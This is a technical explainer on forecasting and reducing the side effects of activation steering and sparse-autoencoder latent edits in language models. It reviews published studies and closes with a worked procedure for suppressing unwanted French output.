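### A cosine depends on the choice of inner product

The decoder directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular. If we double the first coordinate of the model's final activation vector and halve the first coordinate of every token's output vector, every logit stays the same, because a logit is the inner product of those two vectors. But the two directions become (2, 1) and (2, −1), and their cosine is 0.6.

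*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) states that any invertible matrix $A$ can transform the output vectors without changing the model's predictions, provided $A^{-\top}$ transforms the activations. The predictions therefore can't show which cosine is right.

In 2024, Park, Choe and Veitch proposed choosing the inner product so that concepts that can vary independently, such as a noun's language and its grammatical number, have perpendicular directions. They call this the causal inner product. As *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) explains, their concrete version uses the output vector of a token drawn at random from the vocabulary, with every token equally likely. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of these vectors, the inner product is

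$$\langle x, y \rangle_C = x^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} y .$$

*When Language Representations Interact* (2026) gives an equivalent method, which multiplies every output vector by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ and then uses the ordinary inner product. This multiplication, called whitening, makes the output vectors vary equally in all directions.

The formula applies to directions in the space of output vectors. A steering direction belongs to the space of activations, which transforms the opposite way, so the matching product is $d_i^{\top} \Sigma\, d_j$. Adding $d_i$ or $d_j$ to the final activation vector changes every token's logit, and the product is the covariance of the two lists of changes across the vocabulary. Two edits are perpendicular under this product when their direct effects on the logits are uncorrelated.

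The output vectors may not be the right guide to the side effects of edits at a middle layer. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) instead defines an inner product on the activations, under which the basic units of the representation should be perpendicular. No inner product can make them all exactly perpendicular when they outnumber the dimensions.

The cosine that best predicts side effects also seems to vary from model to model. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured how steering one behaviour changed others and tried to predict these changes from the cosines between steering directions. The ordinary cosine explained 6% of the variation in side effects in Gemma 3 4B, 1% in Gemma 3 12B and 19% in Qwen2.5 7B. Whitening with the covariance of the activations raised the figure to about 21% and 23% in the two Gemma models but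 lowered it to about 17% in Qwen. The developer would therefore have to measure the side effects she hopes to predict before she could tell which cosine works for her model.

### The encoder–decoder product

The product $v_i \cdot d_j$ avoids this problem because it multiplies a direction that writes by a direction that reads. If we double a coordinate of the activations, we have to halve the matching encoder weight to keep the latent's score the same, so the product doesn't change. Shi and colleagues make the same distinction, writing $W^{\top}W$ for the geometry of the features and $V^{\top}W$ for what a linear decoder reads, where the columns of $V$ are the reading directions.

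This estimator can also predict which latents an edit would switch on or off in a given text. For each latent $i$, the developer adds $\alpha\,(v_i \cdot d_j)$ to the latent's score and checks whether this moves the score across its threshold.

The list can contradict a ranking by crowding. Suppose latents A and B both fire on French, A's nearest neighbour is a latent for Belgian towns, and B's is a latent for Italian.

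| | Latent A | Latent B |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the neighbour's decoder direction | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Product with the neighbour's encoder direction | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| Rise in the neighbour's score after adding 4 units | 0.2 | 1.2 |

If we count only the nearest neighbour, feature A appears riskier to edit than feature B because it is more crowded. By the encoder–decoder product, B is six times as risky as A. Suppose the neighbouring features start at a score of zero and fire above 1. Adding 4 units of B then activates the Italian feature, but adding 4 units of A does not activate the Belgian towns feature.

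An encoder can easily behave this way. If A's direction is (1, 0) and the decoder direction for Belgian towns is (0.5, 0.87), an encoder direction of (0.05, 1.13) responds to Belgian towns at full strength and barely responds to A. But a later layer of the model may read Belgian towns along the decoder direction instead, which would make A the riskier latent. When the two estimators rank the latents differently, the developer has a good reason to test both.

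She could also apply the encoder of a later layer's autoencoder to the vector, to see which later latents the edit would affect. That calculation leaves out everything the layers in between do to the vector.

### The direct effect on the logits

Multiplying $d_j$ by the output weights gives the amount each logit would change if the vector reached the output unaltered. The developer can read the result as a list of tokens, so if the French latent raises the logits of a group of Arabic words as well as French ones, she can see this before steering. She should first subtract the average change across all tokens, since adding the same amount to every logit doesn't affect the probabilities. She can also weight each token by how often it is a plausible next word, as the effectiveness formula for virtual weights does.

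A narrow effect and a broad one can have the same total length. A latent that changes 4 logits by 1 each and one that changes 400 logits by 0.1 each both have a total length of 2. Entropy, which measures how evenly the changes are spread, distinguishes them.

The estimate is most useful for edits near the end of the model, because it leaves out all the layers after the edit. It also leaves out the final normalisation and, in Gemma 2, a last nonlinear step that limits large logits.

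### Weighting the overlap by activity

As described earlier, Costa and Tolooshams weight an overlap by the average product of the two features' strengths. Steering adds the second term in the formula, $\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[z_i]$.

In the example above, suppose that the Belgian towns feature has an average strength of 0.02 on the text where the developer will use the model, and the Italian feature has an average strength of 1. Each unit of steering then adds 0.01 to the weighted overlap for A and 0.2 for B. Weighting by activity also reverses the order given by crowding. The weights depend on the text, however, so A could come out worse on a Belgian travel site.

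Measuring how often rare latents co-activate takes a lot of text. If two latents each fire independently on one token in a thousand, they fire together on about one token in a million. In one of Khan and colleagues' experiments, 59 of 75 latents never fired on the 99 prompts used to measure co-activation, so their scores were necessarily zero. The formula also gives almost no weight to a latent that is nearly always off, even though steering could switch it on.

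### Gradients and trial runs

The gradient estimate accounts for the input and the layers after the edit, within the limits of the first-order expansion described earlier. The amount of computation it needs depends on what the developer wants to predict. A backward pass from one later feature gives a gradient that she can multiply by every decoder direction in the dictionary. To compare all 65,536 latents on 100 texts for one outcome, such as the logit of a refusal, she would need 100 backward passes. Testing each latent on each text directly would take about 6.6 million trial runs.

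Gradients don't save compute when a researcher has already chosen one latent to edit and wants to know how the edit affects everything else. Computing derivatives forward from the edit gives its first-order effect on all later features, but this takes at least as much compute as running the edited model, which gives the actual effect.

A trial run of the edit captures the effects of thresholds, normalisation and compensation by later layers, but it can miss rare side effects. If an edit damages the answers to 1% of prompts, a trial on 100 random prompts has a 37% chance of including none of those prompts. A trial at one strength also can't show where the next threshold lies, so the edit should be tested at the planned strength and at a few lower and higher ones.

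### A test on 1,200 latents

Evan Duan tested several of the statistics that take less compute in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*. The study used 300 latents from each of the released autoencoders for GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each latent, Duan added its decoder direction at strength 1.0 to the last token of 48-token passages from Wikipedia. The passages included some where the latent fired strongly, some chosen at random, and some where it fired weakly or not at all.

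Duan measured two kinds of side effect. Stability is the consistency of an edit's effect across contexts. If $\Delta\ell_a$ is the list of logit changes in context $a$, and $\overline{\Delta\ell}$ is the average list over all $n$ contexts, the stability of latent $j$ is

$$S_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{a=1}^{n} \big|\cos(\Delta\ell_a,\, \overline{\Delta\ell})\big| .$$

A signed version omits the absolute value, so effects that point the opposite way lower the score.

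Collateral spread is the amount of disturbance in other latents. Duan counted how many latents of a second autoencoder, at a later layer, changed by more than 0.05. The count covered a fixed panel of frequently active latents, 1,024 of them in Llama. Dividing the average count $C_j$ by the average length $E_j$ of the logit change gives the collateral spread per unit of effect:

$$\widetilde{C}_j = \frac{C_j}{E_j} .$$

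Duan predicted these scores with ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large coefficients. The main set of predictors covered decoder crowding, the lengths of the encoder and decoder directions, firing patterns, co-activation and the direct logit effect, but not how strongly each latent fires. Duan fitted the model to four fifths of the latents and predicted the rest, rotating the held-out fifth until every latent had a prediction.

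The table gives Spearman rank correlations, which compare the order of the predictions with the order of the measurements. A value of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The gains are averages over eight measures of stability, collateral spread and related effects.

| | GPT-2 small | Pythia-70M | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over using firing frequency alone | +0.390 | +0.421 | +0.193 | +0.451 |
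| Gain over using firing strength alone | +0.249 | +0.299 | +0.182 | +0.386 |
| Correlation for signed stability | 0.554 | 0.590 | 0.396 | 0.447 |
| Correlation for number of latents disturbed | 0.556 | 0.613 | 0.381 | 0.631 |
| Best single predictor | Crowding, 0.466 with latents disturbed | Size of direct logit effect, 0.391 with latents disturbed | Length of encoder direction, 0.350 with signed stability | Size of direct logit effect, 0.464 with latents disturbed |

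Statistics that take little compute can partly predict side effects. But the best predictor differs between models, so the developer can't assume that the best one for GPT-2 small will work for her model. In Pythia-70M, crowding was the best predictor of stability (−0.360), but the geometric statistics together barely predicted how many latents an edit disturbed (0.087).

Some of the differences between models probably come from where Duan made the edits. In Pythia-70M, only one layer remained after the edit, so the direct logit effect had little chance to change, and the stability scores were above 0.8. Stability was about 0.6 in GPT-2 small, where four layers remained, and about 0.2 in Gemma and Llama, where 13 and 15 remained. We expect effects to become less consistent as they pass through more nonlinear layers. Testing edits at several depths in one model would show whether depth also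 determines the best predictor.

The Llama results are also harder to interpret because its decoder directions vary in length and Duan added them without rescaling, so longer directions made larger edits. The length of the direction correlated at 0.727 with the size of the effect. The direct logit effect also grows with this length, which may partly explain why it predicted well in Llama. Duan then removed the part of the stability scores that could be explained by the size of the effect and the latent's normal activity. The scores kept some predictive power in GPT-2 small, Pythia and Llama. In Gemma, the correlation for the unsigned stability score was close to zero both before and after this correction.

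The study's only encoder measures were length and the cosine between each latent's own encoder and decoder directions, so it didn't test the products between different latents. It also didn't multiply overlap by co-activation.

### How useful is a correlation of 0.466?

Crowding accounts for about 22% of the variance in the ranks (0.466 squared). The full set of predictors accounts for between 15% (in Gemma) and 40% (in Llama) of the variance.

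If crowding and side effects both follow bell curves, the more crowded of two random latents would disturb more latents 66% of the time. Among the least crowded tenth of the dictionary, about one latent in six would still disturb more than the median latent does. Crowding is therefore a reasonable way to shorten a long list of candidates, but low crowding is weak evidence that editing a particular latent will have few side effects.

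Duan tested this kind of use directly. Duan used the regression to rank held-out latents, then compared, on fresh passages, those predicted to be cleanest with those predicted to be messiest. The main test used only geometric statistics for GPT-2 small and all the statistics except firing strength for the other models. A dagger marks differences significant at the 5% level.

| Model | Latents per group | Stability, clean and messy | Collateral spread per unit of effect, clean and messy |
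|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 32 | 0.610 and 0.538† | 3.49 and 4.01† |
| Pythia-70M | 30 | 0.879 and 0.803† | 0.682 and 0.707 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 25 | 0.174 and 0.214 | 0.433 and 0.450† |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25 | 0.220 and 0.212 | 0.209 and 0.281† |

The cleaner group did significantly better on both measures only in GPT-2 small. Its advantage in collateral spread there is the less certain of the two, because it is no longer significant under the stricter of Duan's two corrections for testing several hypotheses. The largest practical gain was in Llama, where the cleaner group had about a quarter less collateral spread for the same size of effect.

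A developer without a forecast would pick a latent at random or by its label, so randomly chosen latents are a more realistic baseline than the messiest ones. In Gemma, the clean group had almost the same collateral spread as randomly chosen latents (0.433 against 0.434), so there the ranking seems better at identifying latents to avoid than at finding unusually clean ones. In GPT-2 small, the clean group's spread was lower (3.49 against 3.83), but not significantly, although the group was significantly more stable.

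The results come from a single-author preprint with small groups, and nearly all were measured at one strength. When Duan repeated the GPT-2 comparison at a strength of 2, the clean group was still more stable, but its advantage in collateral spread was no longer significant. When Llama's dictionary was replaced with one four times as wide, most of the predictive gain remained (+0.420 over frequency), but the full set of predictors no longer significantly separated clean latents from messy ones on either main measure.

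Measuring side effects through a second autoencoder adds errors. If that autoencoder splits one feature into three latents, the same disturbance can count three times. The panel also contains only frequently active latents, so it misses damage to rare features.

### Crowded latents need smaller edits

Khan and colleagues used crowding to predict how strong an edit must be to work. They steered with latents associated with refusal and recorded the smallest strength that raised the refusal rate on 100 safety-related prompts by 10 percentage points. More crowded latents generally needed less strength. The rank correlation was −0.546 at one layer of Gemma 2 9B, their strongest result, but only between −0.16 and −0.27 in Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen3 8B, crowding didn't predict the required strength among the latents that worked.

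A latent's neighbours may explain the pattern. In Gemma 2 9B, the neighbours of easily steered latents were about 3.4 times as aligned with the refusal direction as the neighbours of hard-to-steer latents. Pushing an easily steered latent probably also pushes a group of related ones, which adds to the intended effect.

Crowding is harder to use as a risk score when latents need edits of different strengths to change the behaviour. Suppose that editing a crowded latent disturbs 3 unrelated latents per unit of strength and editing an isolated one disturbs 2. At equal strength, the crowded latent looks worse. But if the crowded latent needs 2 units to change the behaviour and the isolated one needs 5, editing the crowded latent disturbs 6 others and editing the isolated one disturbs 10. Duan's correlation of 0.466 comes from edits of equal strength, so we can't use it to determine which latent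 does less harm for the same benefit. Dividing by the size of the logit change only partly solves this, because that size includes unwanted changes as well as wanted ones.

Khan and colleagues didn't measure side effects, so their work doesn't replicate Duan's. Their keyword search for refusals also missed 42.5% of the refusals in a check, so some latents may have worked at lower strengths than the paper recorded.

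They also compared crowding, which is calculated from the weights, with a small trial. For 89 latents in Gemma 2 2B, the change in refusals at a strength of 1 predicted the required strength less well (−0.339) than crowding did (−0.435). The median latent needed a strength of 3, so many had probably not begun to have an effect at 1.

### Forecasting a particular side effect

A developer can't use a latent's risk score to decide whether to test Italian, arithmetic or refusals. Ong and colleagues tried to predict which behaviours an edit would change and in which direction. They edited with steering vectors rather than latents. Each vector is the difference between the average activations on prompts that express a behaviour and on prompts that suppress it.

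The researchers steered each behaviour at five strengths on 96 prompts, sampling four answers each time. This produced about 128,000 answers for each of the three models. Another language model scored every answer on 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness and empathy. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs tested showed a significant side effect.

Many effects depended on which of the two behaviours was steered. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18% to 26% had opposite signs. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so a prediction based on it must be wrong about one of the two effects in each of these pairs.

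Ong and colleagues therefore used different directions for writing and reading. If $s$ is the steering vector, their forecast for behaviour $k$ is

$$r_k \cdot (P s).$$

The probe $r_k$ predicts the score for behaviour $k$ from the activations at a later layer. The matrix $P$ predicts those later activations from the activations at the edited layer, four or five layers earlier. Both were fitted on unedited text. The formula has the same form as a virtual weight, with a fitted matrix in place of the model's own matrix. Because $P$ is fixed, the forecast is the same for every input.

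The table gives the average rank correlation between the predicted and measured effects of a held-out steering vector. It covers the 37 to 46 behaviours in each model that the probes could detect reliably.

| Forecast | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cosine | 0.145 | 0.135 | 0.282 |
| Whitened cosine | 0.244 | 0.274 | 0.248 |
| Probe applied directly, $r_k \cdot s$ | 0.288 | 0.338 | 0.248 |
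| Probe after the fitted matrix, $r_k \cdot (Ps)$ | 0.354 | 0.393 | 0.352 |
| Probe applied to the actual change after steering | 0.327 | 0.447 | 0.343 |
| Measured effects of the most similar vector | 0.466 | 0.518 | 0.523 |

The fitted matrix improves on both cosines, but its correlations fall to between 0.22 and 0.30 across all 67 behaviours. It predicts the direction of an effect better than the size. In the tenth of cases where it predicted the largest effects, it got the sign right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. But the ordinary cosine got the sign right 66% to 75% of the time on its own top tenth, and the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant in any of the models.

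How easily a behaviour changes under any edit predicted the size of side effects better than the new forecast did. Ong and colleagues averaged each behaviour's response to the other steering vectors and picked the five behaviours with the largest predicted responses. Between 42% and 54% of these picks were among the largest tenth of effects, compared with 25% to 34% of picks based on the new forecast and 49% to 52% of picks based on the measured effects of the most similar vector. The developer could therefore keep a list of behaviours that change easily in her model and test those after every edit.

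A low cosine between two directions is not enough reason to skip testing for side effects. In Gemma 3 4B, the cosine between a steering vector and the refusal direction had a correlation of only 0.01 to 0.24 with the vector's measured effect on refusals. These findings concern whole behaviours, which were scored by a language model. Its ratings agreed well enough with a human's on only 4 of the 15 behaviours checked. Predictions of the narrower effects of single latents could be more or less accurate.

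The probes seem to limit the forecasts more than the fitted matrix does. When Ong and colleagues ran the edit and applied the same probes to the actual change in activations, the forecasts improved clearly only in Gemma 3 12B. They then fitted new reading directions to the measured side effects of other edits. When they applied these directions to the actual change in activations from a held-out edit, the correlation rose to between 0.65 and 0.70. A developer using this method would still have to run her edit, but wouldn't have to score the edited model's answers on every behaviour.

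## Can edits be made cleaner?

A forecast can help the developer avoid a risky latent, but it doesn't make any particular edit cleaner. Researchers have tried to make edits cleaner by pushing dictionary directions apart, choosing latents or building vectors more carefully, editing only where a feature is active, and training models whose weights are mostly zero.

### Making the directions more orthogonal

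Miller and colleagues, whose theorem ties smaller overlaps to a smaller bound on side effects, trained autoencoders with a penalty on overlap. For an activation $h$ with reconstruction $\hat{h}$, their loss is

$$\frac{\|\hat{h} - h\|}{\|h\|} + \lambda \sum_{i < j} (d_i \cdot d_j)^2 .$$

The first term is the relative reconstruction error, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the overlap penalty. Comparing every pair of the 65,536 latents would take too much compute, so each training step computes the penalty on only 1,024 randomly chosen latents.

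A more orthogonal dictionary doesn't make an existing model's features more orthogonal. Suppose a model reads two features along $w_1$ and $w_2$, which overlap by 0.3. A dictionary could use the perpendicular directions $d_1 = w_1$ and $d_2 = (w_2 - 0.3\,w_1)/0.95$ and still reconstruct every activation in that plane. But adding one unit of $d_1$ would still raise the model's readout of feature 2 by 0.3, because later layers read that feature along $w_2$. The dictionary would also describe the model less accurately, because reconstructing feature 2 alone takes 0.3 units of $d_1$, so the latent for $d_1$ has to fire even when feature 1 is absent.

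Miller and colleagues therefore changed the model as well. They fine-tuned a released autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B, allowing 20 latents to fire at once, and froze its decoder. They inserted the autoencoder after layer 13, so later layers received only its reconstruction, and retrained the model around it with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which adds small trainable matrices to the existing weights. Both stages used a collection of 395,000 maths problems and together took about 24 hours on four GPUs. They repeated this for $\lambda$ = 0, $10^{-6}$, $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-4}$.

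For the main test, they found 12 latents for men's first names and took 30 problems about men from GSM8K. They put each name into each problem and swapped its latent for each of the other 11, which made 3,960 cases. Wherever the name appeared, they set its latent to zero and the new name's latent to 200. A clean edit would change the name in the model's answer without changing the reasoning.

With the strictest penalty, the right new name appeared 74.9% of the time, compared with 62.2% without a penalty. The old name almost always disappeared in both cases, and accuracy on the problems did not differ significantly.

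They also measured how much the rest of the answer changed. Text overlap is the length of the longest sequence of tokens that appears in the same order in both the edited and unedited answers, divided by the length of the unedited answer. Latent change is how much the distributions of active latents differ between the two answers, measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence. A cleaner edit has higher text overlap and lower latent change.

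| Measure | No penalty | $\lambda = 10^{-6}$ | $\lambda = 10^{-5}$ | $\lambda = 10^{-4}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, text overlap | 0.763 | 0.746 | 0.730 | 0.773 |
| Names, latent change | 0.222 | 0.254 | 0.235 | 0.214 |
| Animals, text overlap | 0.761 | 0.793 | 0.797 | 0.819 |
| Animals, latent change | 0.259 | 0.243 | 0.229 | 0.246 |
| Locations, text overlap | 0.898 | 0.894 | 0.871 | 0.894 |
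| Locations, latent change | 0.236 | 0.246 | 0.251 | 0.182 |

For names, the strictest penalty barely improved either measure, and the weaker penalties did worse than no penalty. Each penalty had one trained model, so some of these differences may come from chance in training. The gain in text overlap from the strictest penalty (0.010) is smaller than the loss from the next strictest (0.033).

Miller and colleagues write that text overlap rose significantly on the location data, but their tables show that it fell slightly there and rose substantially on the animal data. They also write that latent change fell significantly on every data set, although for animals the confidence intervals with and without the penalty overlap. The animal data set has only 16 problems, and the location data set has only 7.

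The results also depend on the strength of the edit. At a strength of 200, the new animal appeared 93.4% of the time with the strictest penalty and 90.6% without one. At a strength of 10, it appeared only 48.7% of the time with the penalty and 65.3% without, and the old animal remained more than twice as often with the penalty (34.4% against 14.7%). For locations at a strength of 200, the new word appeared slightly less often with the penalty (56.4% against 60.0%).

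The strictest penalty also left about a third fewer latents in use. A smaller set of directions can have less overlap, which may explain part of the improvement. A second experiment, on Llama 3.2 1B with 14,336 latents, supported the main result. Stricter penalties made the new name appear more often, without a significant change in accuracy.

Stable accuracy is a weak test of these edits, because changing a person's name shouldn't affect the arithmetic. In one example, when the researchers replaced the latent for "Mike" with one for aquariums, the model wrote about "Aquaman" and still got the right answer. The performance tests also covered only mathematics, the subject of the retraining, so the developer would need to check that a refitted model still handled French, Italian and everything else she cares about.

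Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *OrtSAE*, changed the dictionary and left the language model alone. They also used Gemma 2 2B and 65,536 latents. At each training step, they divided the latents at random into eight groups, found each latent's largest cosine with another member of its group, and penalised the mean of the squares of those cosines. This mainly separates close neighbours, whereas the penalty above counts every pair it samples. The OrtSAE penalty ignores nearly opposite directions, although an edit disturbs those too.

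The average cosine similarity between a latent and its nearest neighbour was 2.7 times lower than in a standard autoencoder and close to the value for random starting directions. With 70 latents active on average, absorption fell by 65% and reconstruction was only slightly worse.

The results for edits were mixed. The new dictionary scored 6% better than standard ones in a test where experimenters set latents to zero to remove a misleading association, such as one between gender and profession. But it did no better on RAVEL, a benchmark that tests whether an edit can change one attribute of something, such as a city, without changing unrelated attributes. RAVEL is the more direct test of side effects, and its result fits the example above, in which a tidier dictionary left the model's own readouts unchanged.

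*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) penalises the encoder–decoder products from the previous section, rather than decoder overlaps, in the top level of a two-level dictionary. The penalty was meant to avoid duplicate latents, but it should also reduce how much editing one latent changes the others' scores.

Complete orthogonality may be the wrong goal. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) describes an autoencoder that keeps interference low between levels of a hierarchy of concepts but allows it within a level. If a model gives French and Italian overlapping directions because the languages are related, making their latents orthogonal would misrepresent the model.

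### Choosing latents that affect the output

A latent can activate on a feature in the input without having much influence on the model's output. Steering with such a latent must be strong to work, which increases the side effects. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, therefore score latents by their effect on the output.

For each latent, they list the 20 tokens with the largest direct logit effects. They then amplify the latent strongly while the model reads a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and find the listed token that ranks highest among the model's predictions. If its rank is $r$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens and its probability is $p$, they calculate

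$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right) p .$$

The output score is the increase in this value compared with the unedited model. Scoring a latent takes about one run of the model.

In Gemma 2 2B, a latent for the word "primary" at layer 8 had an output score near zero. Moderate steering had no clear effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school". A latent for hair at layer 22 scored 0.81 and, at a suitable strength, produced a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair. High scores were mostly in later layers, but the score also helped choose among latents within those layers.

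On AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, Arad and colleagues kept only latents with an output score of at least 0.1. Filtering raised their result for Gemma 2 9B from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31, factors of about 1.9 and 1.2. They describe the improvement as two- to threefold because they compare their filtered results with lower ones that the benchmark's creators had published. Prompting scored about 1.07 at both layers.

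The filtered averages also leave out concepts whose latents failed the filter, so they don't help a developer who needs one of those concepts. The benchmark measures whether the text contains the concept, is fluent and follows the instructions, so it can miss damage to an unrelated feature. Choosing a latent with a high output score may still make an edit cleaner indirectly, by allowing a smaller push. For the French edit, the developer would reverse the test and look for latents that make French words less likely when she turns them down.

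Several latents may work better than one when a dictionary has split a feature. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that picking the latents most strongly correlated with a behaviour is not the best way to choose a set for steering. Latents close to the direction of a probe for the behaviour tended to be similarly effective, so including them could capture parts of the feature that the correlations miss. But each extra latent brings its own overlaps, so adding one is worthwhile only if it lets the developer reduce the total strength.

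### Building a vector from its measured effects

Another option is to build a new steering vector instead of using a decoder direction. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, 2024) illustrates why this is needed. One latent fires on months in dates such as "1st of January", but steering along its decoder direction made Gemma 2 2B write the digits of years, since a year usually comes next.

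They collected 50,000 steering vectors and scaled each one to raise the model's loss by 0.5. For each vector, they let the steered model write text, ran a 16,384-latent autoencoder on that text, and recorded how the average strength of every latent differed from its average in unsteered text. They then fitted a linear formula that predicts the list of changes $\hat{y}$ from a steering vector $x$:

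$$\hat{y} = xM + b .$$

To raise latent $j$, they used the vector

$$s = \frac{M_j}{\|M_j\|} - \frac{Mb}{\|Mb\|},$$

rescaled to length one. Column $M_j$ is the direction that should raise latent $j$ most for its length. The list $b$ contains the predicted changes common to all steering vectors, and subtracting $Mb$ counteracts them.

They compared methods on nine topics by having a language model score the text for producing the topic and for coherence, then multiplying the two scores. With each method at its best strength, the new vectors averaged 0.360, decoder directions 0.129, and differences between average activations on contrasting texts 0.217. For French, the scores were 0.319, 0.059 and 0.268, in the same order. The new vectors scored highest on seven of the nine topics.

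The formula doesn't hold the other latents fixed, though. It finds a strong direction for the target and removes the general effects of steering, but side effects specific to that direction can remain. The measurements also take a lot of compute. Chalnev and colleagues describe sampling 896 texts of 32 tokens per vector, or about 1.4 billion tokens for 50,000 vectors. Once fitted, the formula covers every latent in the dictionary, but it can't target a feature that the dictionary lacks.

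The developer could protect a short list of features more cheaply by extending the earlier formula that cancelled an edit's immediate effect on one feature. If the columns of $R$ are the directions along which the model reads them, she can steer with

$$v = d_j - R\,(R^{\top} R)^{-1} R^{\top} d_j ,$$

which leaves all of those linear readouts unchanged at the edited layer. Protecting 100 random directions in 2,304 dimensions would remove about 4.3% of the edit's squared length on average. Close relatives such as Italian would cost more, because they share more of the French direction, and later layers could still reintroduce some of the effect.

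### Editing only where the feature is active

A steering vector added everywhere also changes text that needs no correction. If the vector targets French and 1% of the tokens are French, the other 99% of the edits can only do harm. Conditional steering applies the vector only when some condition holds. Chalnev and colleagues credit Lee and others with introducing it in 2024.

Subtracting a latent's contribution is already conditional, because $z_j$ is zero wherever the latent is inactive. A developer could make a fixed steering vector conditional by adding it only where $z_j$ exceeds a threshold. Either way, the edit depends on how well the latent detects the feature.

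Suppose that a share $\pi$ of tokens contain French, and that the latent fires on a share $r$ of those tokens and a share $f$ of the rest. The edit then acts on a share

$$r\pi + f(1 - \pi)$$

of all tokens. The table shows the result when $\pi$ is 1% and $r$ is 90%.

| False alarm rate $f$ | Tokens edited | Share of the edited tokens that aren't French |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 10% |
| 0.5% | 1.4% | 35% |
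| 5% | 5.9% | 85% |

At a false alarm rate of 0.5%, the edit changes only one in 200 non-French tokens. If the damage per wrongly edited token is the same as before, the total damage to non-French text falls by a factor of 200. But the edit misses 10% of the French tokens, and a third of the tokens it changes are not French. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more French tokens.

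A French latent will probably activate by mistake more often on Italian, Catalan or an English paragraph about Paris than on arithmetic, so the remaining damage would mostly affect the features closest to the one she is editing. Absorption also causes systematic misses, as when the latent for words starting with S failed to activate on "short".

Even a low rate of false alarms per token can affect most answers. If false alarms occurred independently on 0.5% of tokens, 92% of 500-token answers would contain at least one, and attention could carry its effect to later tokens. In practice, false alarms probably cluster in particular texts, so fewer answers would be affected, but more severely.

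Timing matters for the French edit as well. A latent that recognises French words may fire only after the model has already written one, so the edit could prevent only the French that would follow. The developer would need a latent that fires just before the switch, or a rule that applies the edit based on the conversation, such as whether the user wrote in English.

O'Brien and colleagues held their refusal latent at 10 or 12 on every prompt, including school maths problems. Applying the edit only to prompts that a detector flagged as resembling harmful requests would probably have preserved most of the benchmark scores. It might still have damaged answers to harmless questions about medicines or explosives, which the detector would be more likely to flag by mistake.

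A conditional edit acts on few inputs, so an average benchmark score would hide most of its damage. The developer should therefore report results separately for inputs where the latent fires.

### Training models with mostly zero weights

All of these methods work with a model whose features share weights. In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI described a different approach in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after each update, set all but the largest entries in every weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

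A weight of zero can't carry interference. In a post on *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao describes weight sparsity as a straightforward way to ensure that a network has no interference weights, provided that we treat its neurons and activation coordinates as the features. An edit to one neuron can then directly affect only the few places that neuron connects to.

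Gao and colleagues tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether a string should end with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of components, or circuit, that could do the task with every other component fixed at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same training loss.

The quotation-mark circuit has 12 components and 9 connections. Its four main parts, two neurons and two attention channels, have 41 connections to the rest of the network. Someone planning to edit them could therefore check each of the other 32 connections for side effects, which would be impractical in an ordinary model.

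Another circuit helped predict a failure. It measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from opening brackets over the preceding text. The researchers reasoned that a longer list would dilute the average, and the full model did start outputting the wrong closing brackets on long lists.

Weight sparsity greatly reduces capability. For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero raises the training loss. Larger models partly make up for this, but Gao and colleagues have not been able to scale beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits easy to interpret. They say these models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the most capable ones. In preliminary work, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with learned maps between the two sets of activations. A developer could use this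 to study a model she already has, but errors in the maps would cause further unexpected effects.

A small circuit may also misrepresent the full model. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, reproduced the main results and reports evidence that the circuits do not reflect the model's true computations. Gao and colleagues had shown that removing a circuit severely damages performance on its task, so its components matter, but they may work differently in the full model than in the isolated circuit.

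For example, suppose a neuron normally compares two signals, and the search for a small circuit fixes one of them at its average. The remaining signal may be enough to solve the task, so the circuit would look complete. But editing the neuron could have different effects in the circuit and in the full model, where both signals vary. A circuit for a single task also doesn't show how an edit affects other text. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* (2026) looks at this wider problem by testing whether people can understand individual weights across all the training data.

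### A procedure for one edit

The developer will probably have to make her French edit on the model she has, so she needs a way to compare the available edits. She should first write down what results she will accept. Suppose 10% of the model's answers to English prompts contain unwanted French. She wants to bring this below 1% without losing more than 2 percentage points in French comprehension, Italian or arithmetic.

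She starts with 20 latents that fire on French and screens them using the low-compute estimators from the previous section. She drops those with large predicted effects on features she wants to protect, keeps the three most promising, and checks how often each one fires on text that isn't French. If a latent rarely does, she can also test a conditional version of the edit.

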